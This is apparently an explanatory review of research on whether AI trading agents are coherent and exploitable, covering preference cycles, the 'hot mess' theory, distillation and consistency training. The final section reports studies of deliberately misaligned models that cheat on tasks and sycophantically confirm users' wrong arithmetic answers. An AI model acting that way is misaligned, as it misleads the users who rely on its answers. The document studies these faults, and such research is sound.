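Persuasion can lose an agent money even when it contains no false statements. In Zheng's study, cheerful pictures made models more willing to buy a stock, although their estimates of its quality hardly changed. An agent can also lose money because of the order in which offers arrive. An agent that buys the first acceptable mug for $12, before it sees an identical one for $9, has searched badly, but it may still rank mugs and money consistently. If it would choose the $12 mug even after seeing both offers, it is comparing them badly.

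To tell these losses apart, a researcher can repeat the trades with one thing changed:

| Possible cause of the loss | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Tell the agent the truth about each item | The loss disappears |
| Persuasion | Remove the sales talk and keep the same facts | The loss disappears |
| Order of arrival | Show all the offers together | The agent takes the best one |
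| Preference cycle | Give full information in neutral wording, then offer the swaps around the loop | The agent still pays to return to where it started |
| Random choice that ignores the fee | Offer the swaps around the loop in both directions | The agent pays in both directions |

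## What makes models more consistent: size, reasoning time or training?

If a newer agent loses less to a trader than an older one, the cause is hard to identify because the newer model is often larger, usually reasons for longer before it answers, and was trained differently.

Distillation can distort even a comparison between two sizes from the same family. The small model may copy consistent habits that it would not have developed alone, as Ajayi and colleagues suggested of GPT-5.4 Mini, and this makes size look less important than it is. Distillation is also cheap. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) paid $15 for Grok-3-Mini's written reasoning on 10,000 forecasting questions and used that reasoning to train Qwen3 8B.

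A researcher would have to train several models of different sizes from scratch on the same data to isolate the effect of size. The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate because the same model can answer with reasoning on and off. We can measure the effect of training by testing one model before and after the training.

### Does intelligence make behaviour less coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which is the opposite of Omohundro's forecast. Maximising a utility function is a very strong constraint on behaviour, and Sohl-Dickstein expects it to become harder to satisfy as systems become more complex.

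The first evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. People judged the smarter entities to be less coherent. But *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that the survey went to the author's friends, and opinions about coherence tell us little about whether a trader could exploit the entities being ranked.

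Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". Suppose an item is worth $100, and each of two models gives one of two valuations with equal probability:

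| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | $104 or $112 | $99 or $103 |
| Average answer | $108 | $101 |
| Bias squared | 64 | 1 |
| Variance | 16 | 4 |
| Total error | 80 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 80% |

The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is four times as high because bias fell faster than variance. The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the measure because a nearly faultless model can count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

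### What changes the share of variance

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice exams and software repairs.

| Change | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | Falls |
| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | Rises, but the trend is noisy |
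| Questions that need longer reasoning | Rises |
| Longer reasoning than usual on the same question | Rises |
| Larger reasoning budget | Falls slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Falls |

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions, but on the hardest questions, size reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers saw the same pattern in small models trained from scratch to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Distillation cannot explain that result, but the task is far simpler than trading.

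A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models, which agrees with the gains from reasoning on the value ladders and on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Another result seems to conflict with this. When the researchers split a model's attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. However, the model itself determined how long each attempt ran, and whatever lengthened an attempt may also have made the model's answers vary. The budget result is better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers set the budget themselves.

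### What can a trader do with variance?

The hot mess results don't test whether preference cycles become rarer, because a model can have a cycle without any variance in its errors. This happens if it always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Conversely, a model with a single ranking that sometimes answers at random has variance but no cycle in its majority answers. Bias also requires a correct answer, and there is none when a model chooses between a parrot and a kayak.

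A trader can still exploit variance by asking for a price in several conversations, buying at the lowest answer and selling at the highest. In the example above, he makes $8 per item from the smaller model and $4 from the larger one. He can do this without knowing the item's true value, which he would need to know to profit from bias. His profit therefore depends on the amount of variance rather than its share of the error, so the larger model is safer despite its higher error-incoherence. He would probably do best with items that are hard to value, such as complicated contracts.

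Averaging several answers protects an agent against this. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per question from o4-mini and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the larger model in the example averaged four independent valuations, its variance would fall from 4 to 1.

But taking the majority of repeated answers can make a preference cycle worse, because it removes the random variation that sometimes leads a model to refuse a swap. The model in Goldstein's example with four rankings accepts all three swaps about 22 per cent of the time. If it took the majority of 101 answers before each decision, it would accept all three about 94 per cent of the time.

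### Reasoning may need training to help

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, found that writing out reasoning made older models' judgments less transitive. They tested ten models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, on judging summaries, ranking documents and ordering events. They scored each model by the percentage of five-item sets in which its answers contained no cycle. Random answers would score about 12%.

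Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. Llama 3 8B's score on summaries fell from 91.0 to 65.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models applied different standards in different comparisons. For example, a model might judge one pair of summaries by accuracy and the next by style.

None of these models had a reasoning mode. Reasoning has improved consistency mostly in newer models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason. The benefit of reasoning time therefore probably depends on training, although the comparison is not exact because the tasks also differ.

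Size had a less regular effect in this experiment. Without reasoning, the larger Llama 2 and Phi-3 models did better than the smaller ones in four of six comparisons.

### Does training for accuracy also bring consistency?

Chandak and colleagues give the most direct evidence on the selection argument. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and how well its stated probability matched the outcome. Each answer was scored separately, without comparing it to answers to related questions.

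The researchers then applied Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks to forecasts about events up to 2028. The table shows the average violation, measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee:

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, and both together | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| An event and its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| The same question reworded | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
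| An event and its opposite | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives the overall improvement as 44 per cent, but its detailed results show 15 per cent. On a second measure of inconsistency, the improvement was only 4 per cent.

A reward for accuracy can favour consistency because the truth is consistent. Dragonevskiy extends a theorem showing that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the total squared error whatever happens. We can check this with the rain forecaster from the earlier example:

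| Outcome | Error with 60% and 50% | Error with 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.410 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| No rain | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.610 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The correction reduces the error in both cases, but only by 0.005. As the inconsistency gets smaller, this benefit shrinks faster than the bettor's profit. If the two probabilities added up to 101 per cent instead of 110, the bettor's profit would be a tenth as large, but the reduction in error would be only a hundredth as large. Training for accuracy can therefore leave inconsistencies that barely affect the reward but are still profitable for someone who can bet thousands of times.

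This may be why the improvement was partial, but it does not explain why forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent. That may be because few of the training questions asked for the probability of a yes-or-no event. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove a chosen inconsistency, the check on events and their opposites improved most, so the problem seems easy to fix when targeted.

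Dragonevskiy found a clearer case of accuracy improving without consistency. One group of Qwen2.5 1.5B models learned only to judge statements as true or false. Another had the same training plus a penalty for guaranteed profit and a score for accurate probabilities. The averages over ten runs were:

| | Before training | Judging statements only | With penalty and probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
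| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Profit from a statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from transitivity questions | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |

Ordinary training made the models much more accurate but no less exploitable. On the transitivity questions, which neither group saw in training, ordinary training made the models more exploitable, and the penalty prevented that increase.

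A further test used the probability score without the penalty. This reduced the profit on negations to 0.118, but reducing the profit across formats required the penalty.

### Training for consistency directly

Earlier work had shown that training can make models more consistent. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on people's comparisons of summaries, after reversing 10 per cent of the answers. Its transitivity score rose from 81.1 to 91.9. They then ranked the summaries by their wins and losses, and generated a new set of comparisons that agreed with the ranking. Training on this set raised the score to 95.4, though it was also about twice as large as the original set.

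Neither version helped the model reverse its answer when asked which summary was worse instead of better. Its score on that test was 63.8 before training and about 61 after either version. The score rose to 87.9 only when the researchers added examples of the reversed question.

Training can also improve how models update their probabilities. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the predictions of a model that followed Bayes' theorem. The language models became much better at updating, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

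Andrews proposes a more general method, based on de Finetti's theorem and similar results about choices. Without knowing any correct answers, a developer could generate choice problems automatically, collect the model's answers and penalise inconsistencies. For stated probabilities, the penalty would be the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. For shopping choices, it would be 1 minus the Critical Cost Efficiency Index.

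Another penalty tests whether beliefs and preferences fit together. Suppose a cautious agent sees two price lists for tickets on tomorrow's weather. A rain ticket pays $3 if it rains, and a dry ticket pays $3 if it doesn't:

| Price list | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 10 rain, 8 dry |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 rain, 5 dry |

With the first list, the agent buys more rain tickets even though they cost twice as much. That makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Its choice from the second list makes sense only if it thinks the reverse. The shopping test would miss this contradiction, because the agent could not have afforded the first set of tickets when it bought the second. To measure the violation, Andrews shrinks the larger number in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. Reducing 10 rain tickets by 20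 per cent leaves 8, the same as the number of dry tickets, so the penalty is 0.2.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for training on groups of related answers. They suggest maximising

ordinary training score + λ × average consistency score,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. To discourage preference cycles, a developer could give a score of −1 when three answers form a cycle and 0 when they don't. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to what a model says about itself, rewarding it when its stated rules predict its behaviour. This could make a trading agent easier to check before use, but it would also help a trader who questions the agent first.

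Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on consistency while giving useless answers, or lose flexibility where context should matter. Dragonevskiy's first experiment used the penalty without the probability score, and two of its four runs produced useless answers. The models either gave every statement a 50 per cent chance or gave confident, consistent answers unrelated to the truth. Adding the probability score largely solved the problem, though one of the ten later runs still got clearly worse.

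Some coherence seems to come as a by-product of capability. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences over Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes, and Chandak and colleagues reduced inconsistency without targeting it. But some inconsistency remained, and the largest reductions came when training scored related answers together. An agent of any size will probably need that kind of training to withstand a determined trader.

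### Consistent but wrong

Training a model to agree with itself can also reinforce its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced cheating on tasks but increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

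Africa and Mani propose that these methods tend to remove faults that appear in only some answers and strengthen those that appear in most. Suppose that nine times out of ten, an agent accepts a seller's claim that a price is fair. Training it to give its most common answer would make it accept every time.

Andrews warns that even if a model satisfies every axiom, its beliefs and utility function "could be terrible". In an extreme case, an agent that placed no value on its owner's money could give away the whole account without losing anything by its own standards, so nobody could money-pump it by the definition used here.
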